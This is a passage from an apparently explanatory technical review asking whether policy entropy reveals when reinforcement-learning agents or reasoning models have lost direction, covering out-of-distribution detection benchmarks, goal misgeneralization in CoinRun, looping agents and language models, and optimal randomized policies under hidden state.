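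| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly similar trajectories move apart | 0.539 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated drift from normal values | 0.495 |

These figures compare each score after the anomaly began with the score at the same time step of a matching normal run. When the researchers instead compared late steps with early steps of the same episode, Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.90, but it also scored 0.81 on episodes with no anomaly, so it was mostly detecting that time had passed. Policy entropy could easily have the same problem, since an agent may be more decisive in mid-flight than just above the ground. Any future test of it should also use matching time steps from normal runs.

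Two anomalies were hard for every detector to catch. When the sensor readings arrived a few steps late, the best AUROC was 0.697, because each reading still looked normal by itself. When only the main engine's effect changed, the best AUROC was 0.636. Even PEDM would be troublesome as an alarm, because if it were set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it would also flag 38% of normal ones on average.

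None of the eight detectors uses policy entropy or anything else computed from the policy's action probabilities. They all work from a record of the episode. This is partly because the agent was a deep Q-network, which predicts the reward of each action and has no trained action distribution from which to compute entropy. The benchmark therefore gives evidence that researchers no longer treat entropy as a standard method to beat, but not that it would do worse than the other detectors.

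*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the group's November follow-up, also leaves out policy entropy. It covers fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The new detector, ACTI, compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. These scores are not comparable with the July ones because the main comparison uses only the four anomalies that worked in every environment, which exclude the two hard ones.

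A simpler version of ACTI that only predicts forwards did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Part of the gain came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised AUROC by 0.04 at a medium anomaly strength. PEOC scored each state separately, so averaging might help entropy a little too.

### Novelty and lost direction

None of these AUROC figures measures whether an agent has lost direction. The PEOC experiment counted every state on a new level as a positive case, even if the agent was running straight to the coin.

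Sedlmeier and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to distinguish between states seen in training, new states the policy can handle, and new states it cannot. A policy that generalises well might reasonably have low entropy on new levels, and PEOC's score would then fall because the agent had improved.

Some arithmetic shows how little the PEOC result says about direction. Imagine that entropy were a perfect sign of being lost: always higher when the agent is lost than when it is not, and otherwise distributed alike on old and new levels. If the agent were never lost on familiar levels and lost in a fraction f of unfamiliar states, the AUROC for novelty would be

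AUROC = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

With f = 0.26, this gives 0.63, which is the median for the trained policies. But the same figure could result if entropy responded weakly to new scenery and had nothing to do with whether the agent was lost. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to label each state by what the agent was doing.

OOD-RL-Bench separates novelty from behaviour even more clearly. For five of its nine anomalies, Mittag and colleagues recorded a normal flight and altered the sensor data afterwards, so the anomaly never affected how the agent flew. Four of these five were the easiest to detect, with best AUROCs of at least 0.997. A detector can therefore identify novel sensor data almost perfectly even when the agent's behaviour has not changed.

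In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) aim to detect changes in how the environment responds while the agent still performs as well as before. This makes sense for an early warning, since it is useful to know about a worn part before the robot falls over. It also means the score does not depend on success at the task.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro took the opposite approach. They ran their trained agents in many altered environments and tested the detectors only in those where the agents failed. In one of these, the pole that the agent had to balance was four times its usual length, and an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993. This selection ensures that the agents fail in the unfamiliar environments, but failure does not necessarily mean that an agent has lost direction. It may have been trying to balance the longer pole until the pole fell.

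## Low entropy in failing agents: wrong goals and repeated actions

An agent can fail on unfamiliar inputs without an unusual rise in entropy, so an alarm triggered by high entropy can miss the failure. The agent may skilfully pursue a proxy goal, like the CoinRun agents that run past the coin. It may also get stuck against a wall or in a cycle, with nearly all its probability on the action that keeps it there.

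### Confident pursuit of a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels. To find out what the agents were heading for, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Its goal was therefore closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall" or "reach the coin".

Agents in two maze games behaved similarly. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way.

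These experiments show where the agents went but not how decisive they were. An agent that runs smoothly to the right could still split probability among several actions, such as running and jumping. A later experiment in CoinRun also measured the action probabilities.

### When the agent asks for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's uncertainty about its actions could reveal the misplaced coin. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the right-hand end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose its next action.

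The researchers compared five signals: entropy, the highest action probability, the highest logit, and the probability and logit of the action the agent had chosen. High entropy triggered a request, and so did a low value of any other signal.

The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile, which by definition happens on 20% of training steps. On the new levels, the agent also asked for help on very close to 20% of steps, and the match was just as close at other percentiles.

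This match suggests that moving the coin barely changed the agent's overall uncertainty. A detector that flags the same share of familiar and unfamiliar steps at every threshold has an AUROC of 0.5. The comparison is slightly confounded because the expert's actions affected which places the agent visited.

The agent reached the coin more often with each of the five signals than it did without help, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

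If requests cluster at the wall while their overall share stays the same, they must be rarer than usual elsewhere. Suppose the agent asks in 10% of steps overall and spends half its time at the wall, where it asks in 15% of steps. It would then ask in 5% of steps on the rest of the level. Such an agent would be more certain as it ran past the coin than it usually was in training.

Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked better than using any of the five signals. The agent reached the coin significantly more often for the same amount of help. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong. Late requests also helped less because the expert chose only one action at a time. An agent at the far wall may need dozens of expert actions to get back to the coin, and it can turn right again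 whenever it stops asking.

The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which fits the smallest possible sphere around data from training and flags anything far from its centre. It was barely better than the five signals when applied to the screen image and clearly better when applied to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer, but even then it was only about as good as asking at random. The requests it triggered were spread throughout the level and had no apparent connection to the coin.

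### Whether the agent's features represent the coin

To see how good the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the helper chose whether the agent or the expert would act. One helper took the screen image as input, and the other took only the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method and better than the expert playing alone.

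| What the helper saw | Help rate with the coin present | Help rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the screen called the expert only when the coin was present. The helper that saw the agent's features called the expert more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so calling the expert there was a good strategy for a helper that could not locate the coin. The researchers conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence. If so, no signal computed from those features, including entropy, could respond to a misplaced coin.

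The result is good evidence that the features carry little usable information about the coin, but not proof that they carry none. The helper may have settled on ledges because they worked well enough. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is on screen.

Langosco and colleagues' results are mixed on whether their agents responded to the coin. The critic, the part of the agent's network that predicts future reward, predicted much the same reward with or without a coin on screen. But the agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, even when training had always put it at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have had some effect on their behaviour.

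### Why entropy rises at the wall

Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent realises there is no coin. This fits poorly with their conclusion that its features don't represent the coin. Entropy may instead have risen because the agent could no longer pursue its proxy goal. An agent that has learned to move right has a clear best action until it can go no further.

This interpretation partly supports treating high entropy as a sign of lost direction. The agent was directed while it ran past the coin, when it rarely requested help, and it may well have lost direction at the wall, where it often did. But Trinh and colleagues did not test whether its behaviour at the wall was undirected.

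Unfamiliarity could also explain the rise in entropy. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little or no experience of standing there with nothing to collect. Measuring entropy in the version with the permeable wall would help separate the explanations, because the space beyond that wall is unfamiliar but still leaves room to move right. If entropy stayed low there and rose only at a solid wall, reaching the end of the proxy goal would better explain the rise.

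Even if this interpretation is right, the signal comes late. It depends on whether the agent can still pursue its own goal, which may not be the one its designers intended. In CoinRun, the agent can pursue its proxy goal until the end of the level, by which point it has already passed the coin. Missing the coin matters little in a game, but a robot might already have done damage by the time the signal appeared.

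An agent may never finish pursuing some proxy goals. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward by opening chests with keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Occasionally it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

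### Agents that get stuck

Low entropy can also accompany behaviour that achieves nothing. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent to climb a tower of increasingly difficult floors in a 3D game. In rare cases, the agent got caught on the corner of a door and kept pushing forward, so it never finished the floor. Its policy gave moving forward an extremely high probability there. The agent usually did well with familiar scenery, reaching about the sixth floor on average, but in one of 15 test episodes with one type of scenery it never left the starting floor.

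The researchers suggest that the policy had become too deterministic because the entropy bonus shrank to zero by the end of training. The agent also had almost no memory. It saw only the current image, the two images before it, the time remaining, and whether it had a key. The last two inputs seemed to have little effect. If pushing forward leaves the view unchanged, the network gives nearly the same probabilities at the next step, and the agent pushes forward again.

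How long such an agent stays stuck depends on how much probability is left for other actions. If any other action would free it, the average wait is 1/(1 − p) steps, where p is the probability of moving forward:

| Probability of moving forward | Average wait if one other action frees the agent | Average wait if it takes three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | about 38,000 steps |
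| 1 | Never escapes | Never escapes |

An agent with higher entropy would escape sooner, even if it had no better idea of where to go.

While the agent is stuck, the rule "always push forward" explains its behaviour as well as any goal does, but a goal may still better explain the whole episode, including the rooms it crossed and the doors it opened.

### Loops under greedy action choice

Many deployed systems always take the policy's most probable action (greedy action selection) rather than sampling from its probabilities. Their choice of action is then not random, however high the entropy of the network's output.

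Suppose A and B are adjacent squares in a corridor, with B to the right of A. At A, an agent moves right with probability 0.51 and left with probability 0.49, and at B the probabilities are reversed. If the agent always takes the more probable action, it moves back and forth between A and B forever. Its policy entropy is 0.69 nats at every step, close to the maximum for two actions. If it sampled its actions instead, it would soon leave these two squares.

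*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes this kind of oscillation as a common failure of neural policies that choose actions without randomness. Its method checks whether an agent that has not reached its goal has just returned to the same position with the same neighbours. If so, a simple fixed rule replaces the network's choice.

Two other papers describe agents that got stuck when they acted deterministically. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020), a game character got trapped in a corner, and some randomness helped it escape. The agents in *Learning Object Relation Graph and Tentative Policy for Visual Navigation* (2020) search for household objects and always take the most probable action, and the paper adds a second policy to get them out of deadlocks.

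Keshari's Procgen study shows how much the rule for choosing actions can matter. On new levels of Heist, a maze game, agents completed about 29% of levels when they sampled their actions and about 5% when they chose greedily. Random button presses completed about 32%. A monitor that computes entropy from the network's probabilities would give the same value for the same screen under both rules.

Loops are a likely reason for the poor greedy score, but Procgen's equivalent actions could also contribute. If three buttons that move right have a probability of 0.2 each and one that moves left has 0.25, greedy choice goes left even though the total probability of moving right is 0.6. Greedy choice did better than sampling in two other games, so removing randomness is not always harmful.

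### Repetition loops in reasoning models

A language model can also be treated as a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and sometimes get stuck repeating the same text.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 text units appeared at least 20 times. The table shows how often this happened at a temperature of zero (greedy choice).

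| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same type. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from text that QwQ-32B wrote, yet they looped more than it did. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% of the time on easy ones.

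Two Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about how they would present it. So a loop can begin after a model has done most of its task, as well as when it is stuck.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) created LoopBench, a set of 700 problems such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and examined two models closely. Entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning but dropped towards zero when the text began to repeat. The model's internal state also became almost identical from one repetition to the next.

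Loops of whole sentences often followed an impasse. The text just before these loops contained unusually many words such as "Wait" and "But", which models tend to produce when their entropy is high. This suggests that entropy may rise as a model gets into difficulty and then fall once it starts looping. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers counted words from a list and did not compare entropy before loops with entropy in normal text. But if the pattern is real, someone watching entropy could mistake the start of a loop for a recovery.

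Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal state and found that the model began cycling through the same few groups before its wording repeated. They used these internal states to predict loops. Across eight models, their method caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops before the text began to repeat, usually more than a thousand tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

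### How a loop starts and feeds itself

Pipis and colleagues studied the causes of loops in a small artificial task. A network walks through a graph from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker steps towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

Returning to the start is much easier to learn than finding the right branch. A network that cannot tell the branches apart does best in training by splitting the 0.7 equally among them, at 0.14 each. Returning to the start is then the most probable single action, at 0.3. If the network chooses greedily, it goes to the junction, returns to the start and repeats.

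More generally, suppose the training examples contain an easy action with probability p, and the correct alternative is one of n actions that the network cannot tell apart. The network then gives the easy action probability p and each alternative (1 − p)/n. As the choice gets harder and n grows, greedy selection becomes more likely to pick the easy action.

The trained network had access to its whole path so far, so it would not necessarily loop forever. Even so, when choosing greedily, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

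Entropy is high when this loop starts. At the junction, returning has a probability of 0.3 and each branch has 0.14, so entropy is 1.74 nats, or 97% of the maximum for six actions. Entropy falls later because of how the network responds to its own repetition.

Pipis and colleagues showed this by making one in a thousand training examples a walk that only looped between the start and the junction. The trained network's probability of returning to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

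Bayes' rule explains the rise. One full loop has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary example but is certain in a looping one. Each completed loop therefore multiplies the odds that the current walk is a looping one by about 4.8. The table shows the results at the junction for a learner that applies Bayes' rule perfectly but can't tell the branches apart.

| Completed loops | Probability of returning to the start | Entropy (nats) |
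|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

The learner becomes nearly certain about what comes next without learning anything about which branch is right. Its low entropy is justified because the next text is predictable, but it doesn't measure progress towards the goal.

Real training text also contains some passages that repeat many times, which could have the same effect. Duan and colleagues report that the models they examined gave most weight to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens when predicting the next token. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, they make further repetition more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes a low-entropy state that reinforces itself and is hard to leave.

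A loop can also start when every option is equally easy to learn. In the training examples for a second version of the task, the agent chose among the five branches at random and went back to the start after a wrong one. The trained network gave each branch a probability close to 0.2, but with small errors that tended to favour the same branches on each visit. When the network always took the most probable branch, these errors led it to repeat the same wrong branches, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests. When it sampled branches according to their probabilities, it reached the goal in about 99%.

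### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature usually reduces looping. Duan and colleagues tested openly available models on LoopBench at three settings:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 22% | 25% |
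| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

The higher settings also let the models choose from more candidate tokens, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. Loops of whole sentences were rarer at the highest setting than at the lowest in all twelve reasoning models tested. The higher settings reduced loops of digits less reliably, and in Phi-4-reasoning these loops rose from 20% to 39%.

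Commercial models looped less at their default settings. With reasoning turned on, the rate was about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 23% for MiMo-V2-Flash. These are all 2025 models, and LoopBench's problems were chosen to cause loops, so the rates may be much lower for current models in ordinary use.

A model can loop less without having a better idea of how to proceed. In a version of the graph task where the training examples sometimes tried wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It was no longer stuck in loops, but it still gave the right branch too little probability. When the network's errors were small, as in the version with five equally likely branches, sampling at temperature 1 shortened its walks to about the ideal length.

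Pipis and colleagues found a similar limit in a real model. They took a response in which the smaller OpenThinker3 model had got stuck on a probability problem and cut it off where the final loop began. Then they had the model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue from that point 50 times. At temperature 0.7, one of the smaller model's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the figures were 8 and 32. The extra randomness helped the smaller model, but most of its continuations still made no real progress.

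## High entropy in agents that act optimally

An agent can have high entropy while pursuing its goals as well as possible, or low entropy while achieving nothing. If an agent can see everything relevant to its task and has no opponent, some deterministic policy is optimal, although a random one may do equally well when several actions tie for best. Random choice can be strictly better when part of the situation is hidden, or when an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. Part of the situation can also be hidden in unfamiliar surroundings, because the agent may not know what its observations imply. The best response to distribution shift may therefore be to act more randomly.

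### Equally good actions

Suppose an agent on an open grid has to reach a square three steps to the right and three steps up. It can make the six moves in any of 20 orders, and every order gives a shortest path. If it chooses right or up with equal probability while both are still needed, its policy entropy is 0.693 nats for at least the first three steps, but it always arrives in six steps.

Reward alone does not determine how an agent chooses between equally good actions. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the example of a starting point where going up leads to one good path and going down leads to 99 equally good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not favour either move. Rahme's method chooses down 99 times as often as up, because it favours moves that leave many good outcomes open. An agent using this method has an entropy of 0.06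 nats at the starting point, but it performs no better or worse than an agent that splits evenly (0.69 nats) or one that always goes up (zero).

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, measured how trained agents choose between equally good moves. The agents learned to reach a single goal in a small walled grid using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. Charniak tested them with the goal in squares where it had never been during training. Wherever two moves were equally good, Charniak recorded the difference between their probabilities. The average difference, or imbalance, is 0 if the agent always gives both moves equal probability and 1 if it always puts all the probability on one.

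| Number of training grids | Imbalance, reward only | Imbalance with an added entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Even with the entropy term, the agents split ties less evenly than if every possible split were equally likely, which would give an average imbalance of 0.5. An imbalance of 0.81 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.905 and 0.095, or 0.31 nats of entropy. Ties therefore added much less entropy than they would have if the agents had chosen between tied actions with equal probability. The agents trained on 16 grids solved every test grid with or without the entropy term.

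Ties between actions can matter more in other settings, such as Keshari's Procgen study, where some buttons are equivalent. A distribution shift may also remove an agent's arbitrary preference between equally good actions. If an unfamiliar background changed the probabilities of two such actions from 0.905 and 0.095 to 0.5 each, entropy would more than double, but the agent's path would not get longer.

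### Hidden state and the short corridor

Acting randomly can be strictly better than any fixed choice when different situations look the same to the agent. In a textbook example, the short corridor, three squares run from left to right, with a goal just past the third. The agent starts in the first square and can choose left or right. Choosing left in the first square has no effect, and in the second square the two choices are reversed.

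All three squares look identical to the agent, and its policy is memoryless, meaning that it uses only the current observation. It must therefore choose right with the same probability p everywhere. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the expected number of steps to the goal from each square:

T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁

T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃

T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂

Solving these equations gives

T₁ = 2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

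This is smallest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

| Probability of choosing right | Expected steps to the goal | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 11.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | Never arrives | 0 |

An agent that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. The best memoryless agent is almost as random as a coin toss, and a policy with much lower entropy takes several times as long. But an agent that could see its position, or just count its steps, could choose right, left, right and arrive in three steps with zero entropy.

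Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that the advantage of randomness can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns R and leads to the second state, while B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, B earns R and leads back to the first, while A earns −R and leaves the state unchanged.

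An agent that always takes the same action gets at most one reward before it starts losing R at every step. An agent that chooses A with probability q has a long-run average reward of −R(2q − 1)² per step. This average reaches its maximum of zero when q is 0.5, so the best memoryless policy has the maximum possible entropy.

Singh and colleagues also showed how much better an agent can do with memory. Such an agent can alternate between A and B, so it loses R at most once and then gains R at every step. The table gives total rewards for R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

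| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action, at best | −8 |
| A or B at random | 0 on average |
| Alternating, at worst | 8 |
| Best policy for an agent that can see the state | 10 |

Distribution shift can hide state from the agent. If fog or a faulty sensor means the agent can no longer tell two places apart, the best memoryless policy may change from deterministic to random.

### Opponents

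In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. This is a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities. If the player uses any other probabilities, an opponent who knows them can win on average. For example, if the player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and the other moves with probability 0.3 each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. The player's normalised entropy is still 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, so even a slight drop in entropy can make the player lose on average.

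The right amount of randomness depends on the payoffs. If winning with rock doubled both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, the safe strategy would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its normalised entropy is 0.95. A player who switched to it from the ordinary game's strategy would have lower entropy but would be no less confused.

Unlike the agent in the corridor, a player with memory still needs randomness here. The player can use a record of past rounds to exploit an opponent with a fixed pattern, but an opponent who can predict the player's next move will beat any deterministic rule, however much history the rule uses.

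Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to solving a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function from a set and the agent tries to maximize its worst-case reward. A high-entropy policy may therefore be robust to changes in the task even if the agent never faces an opponent.

### Unfamiliar surroundings as hidden state

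Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training data can make a fully visible world partly hidden. Their example is a robot that feeds otters at different zoos. Each zoo provides a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live, so in principle the robot can see all it needs. But after training on a few zoos, it may misread a new zoo's map. It could also look through the windows of each enclosure, where it would find the otters 95% of the time.

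In the training zoos, reading the map is the better strategy because the robot can learn those maps perfectly, so training for reward favours it. But in new zoos, looking through the windows is better unless the robot reads new maps correctly more than 95% of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent's observations do not reveal everything relevant about the current state. In the epistemic version, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in:

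1. The training data are compatible with many possible environments, some more plausible than others.
2. At the start of each episode, chance selects one of these environments according to its plausibility.
3. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends, without being told which one it is.

If the plausibilities are right, a policy's average score in this imaginary task, the epistemic POMDP, equals its expected score in the real test, so the same policy is best for both. As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally uses memory, and the best memoryless policy is generally stochastic.

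### The repeated-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game to show how ordinary training can fail. The agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

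The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, on 10,000 pictures. To make sure that poor exploration could not explain any failure, they supplied it with the result of every possible guess for every training picture. They then compared three agents on new pictures:

- The DQN gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out.
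- A second agent copied the DQN's first guess and then guessed at random.
- A third agent used a classifier to guess the most likely category first, then the next most likely, and so on.

All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN did worse than the other two on new ones. To see why, suppose the first guess is wrong for 10% of new pictures. The DQN would make 20 wrong guesses on each of these, which averages to 2 per picture across all the new pictures. Guessing at random after the first mistake would lower the average to about 0.9. Working through the categories in order would give at most 0.9, and only 0.1 if the second guess were always right.

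The DQN had learned the optimal policy for its training pictures, where each picture has one correct guess and there is no reason to try another. On an unfamiliar picture, the same policy has zero entropy and fails by repeating the same wrong guess. An agent that instead starts guessing at random after a mistake has high entropy and eventually succeeds.

Charniak found a similar pattern in the grid task. A DQN solved only 5% to 9% of new grids because it got into a loop in nearly all of them. REINFORCE agents, which sampled their moves, solved 18% to 28%. The two kinds of agent learned differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. But Charniak reports that sampling the DQN's moves, with better-rated moves more likely, also greatly improved its results.

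### The square-root rule

The guessing game has an exact solution for memoryless agents. Suppose an agent believes that each label i is correct with probability pᵢ, and guesses it with probability πᵢ at every step. If label i is in fact correct, the number of guesses the agent needs has an average of 1/πᵢ. Averaging over its beliefs gives

expected guesses = Σ pᵢ/πᵢ

The best policy minimises this sum subject to the πᵢ adding up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of probability to label i reduces the sum at a rate of pᵢ/πᵢ². At the minimum, this rate must be the same for every label, because otherwise the agent could improve by moving probability from a label with a low rate to one with a high rate. So πᵢ² is proportional to pᵢ:

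πᵢ = √pᵢ / Σ √pⱼ

Substituting this back into the sum gives an expected number of guesses of (Σ √pᵢ)².

For example, suppose an unfamiliar picture could show a shirt, T-shirt, pullover or coat, and the agent believes these have probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add to 1.8. Dividing each by 1.8 gives a policy of 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, and the agent needs 1.8² = 3.24 guesses on average.

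| Strategy | Expected guesses | Normalised entropy at the first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | Infinite (never succeeds 36% of the time) | 0 |
| Guess each label equally often | 4 | 1.00 |
| Guess each label as often as it is likely to be right | 4 | 0.72 |
| Square-root rule | 3.24 | 0.92 |
| Try the labels in order of likelihood, using memory | 1.6 | 0 |

The agent is certain of the label on a familiar picture, so the rule gives that label a probability of 1 and normalised entropy is zero. Normalised entropy is 0.92 on the unfamiliar picture, so an alarm based on high entropy would go off even though the agent is choosing as well as any memoryless agent can.

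The policy is also more random than the agent's beliefs, whose normalised entropy is 0.72. The agent gives unlikely labels extra probability because it would otherwise take a very long time to find them when they are right. Using policy entropy as a direct measure of the agent's uncertainty would therefore overestimate that uncertainty.

Eysenbach and Levine derived the same rule earlier for whole sequences of actions. They describe an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task without knowing which sequence will succeed. If a cookie is in one of two jars, for example, an agent that always looks in the left jar may never find it. They also give the example of a doctor who prescribes one treatment after another until the patient recovers, but this fits the rule less well because a doctor can remember which treatments have already failed.

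The amount of randomness also depends on how much the agent values its later guesses, even when its knowledge of the picture stays the same. The square-root rule assumes that a wrong guess carries the same penalty whenever it occurs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same beliefs, Ghosh and colleagues' formula for the expected score gives a best memoryless policy of 0.53, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.05, which has a normalised entropy of 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.5 or below, the best policy is to guess "shirt" every time.

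The rule describes the best policy for an unfamiliar picture, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce that policy. The agent can learn the right label for every training picture, so the reward doesn't train it to spread its guesses on pictures it has never seen. If a trained agent's entropy rises after a shift, the agent may be spreading its guesses sensibly, but the cause may also be shrinking features or something else unrelated to strategy.

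### What memory changes

An agent with memory does best by trying the labels in order of likelihood. It needs one guess with probability 0.64, two with probability 0.16, three with probability 0.16 and four with probability 0.04, an average of 1.6. Its policy entropy is zero at every step, even though it is as uncertain about the picture as the memoryless agent. Its uncertainty shows in how its guess changes after each mistake.

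High entropy is therefore easier to justify in a memoryless agent. An agent that can remember its failures wastes effort if it still chooses at random among options it has already ruled out.

But an agent with memory may not learn to use it this way. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained an agent with memory in 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that such an agent can use its past movements to work out which training maze it is in and then follow a memorised route, which doesn't help in a new maze.

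### When uncertainty favours a fixed action

The best policy for an agent that is uncertain about its environment can be deterministic. Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that can stay, for a reward of 0, or make one of two kinds of switch. In one possible environment, the first switch gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2. In the other, these rewards are reversed. If the environments are equally likely, each switch has an average reward of −0.5, so the best memoryless policy is to always stay.

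This policy has zero entropy, yet staying is not the best action in either environment. An agent that knew which environment it was in would always make one of the switches. An observer who saw the uncertain agent settle on staying could mistake its caution for confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that a policy can be optimal in nearly every plausible environment and still do worse than acting at random. Suppose switching gains 1 in 99% of environments and loses 200 in the rest. An agent that always switches loses 1.01 per step on average. An agent that acts at random, switching half the time, loses half as much. An agent that always stays loses nothing, so randomness only partly remedies overconfidence in this case.

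### Randomness in the wrong places

The best memoryless policy is often random, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that adding some randomness everywhere can fail badly. Their proof uses a branching path on which the agent repeatedly chooses left or right. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left, reached by turning left every time, or at the far right, reached by turning right every time. After a failed attempt, the agent returns to the start with no memory of it.

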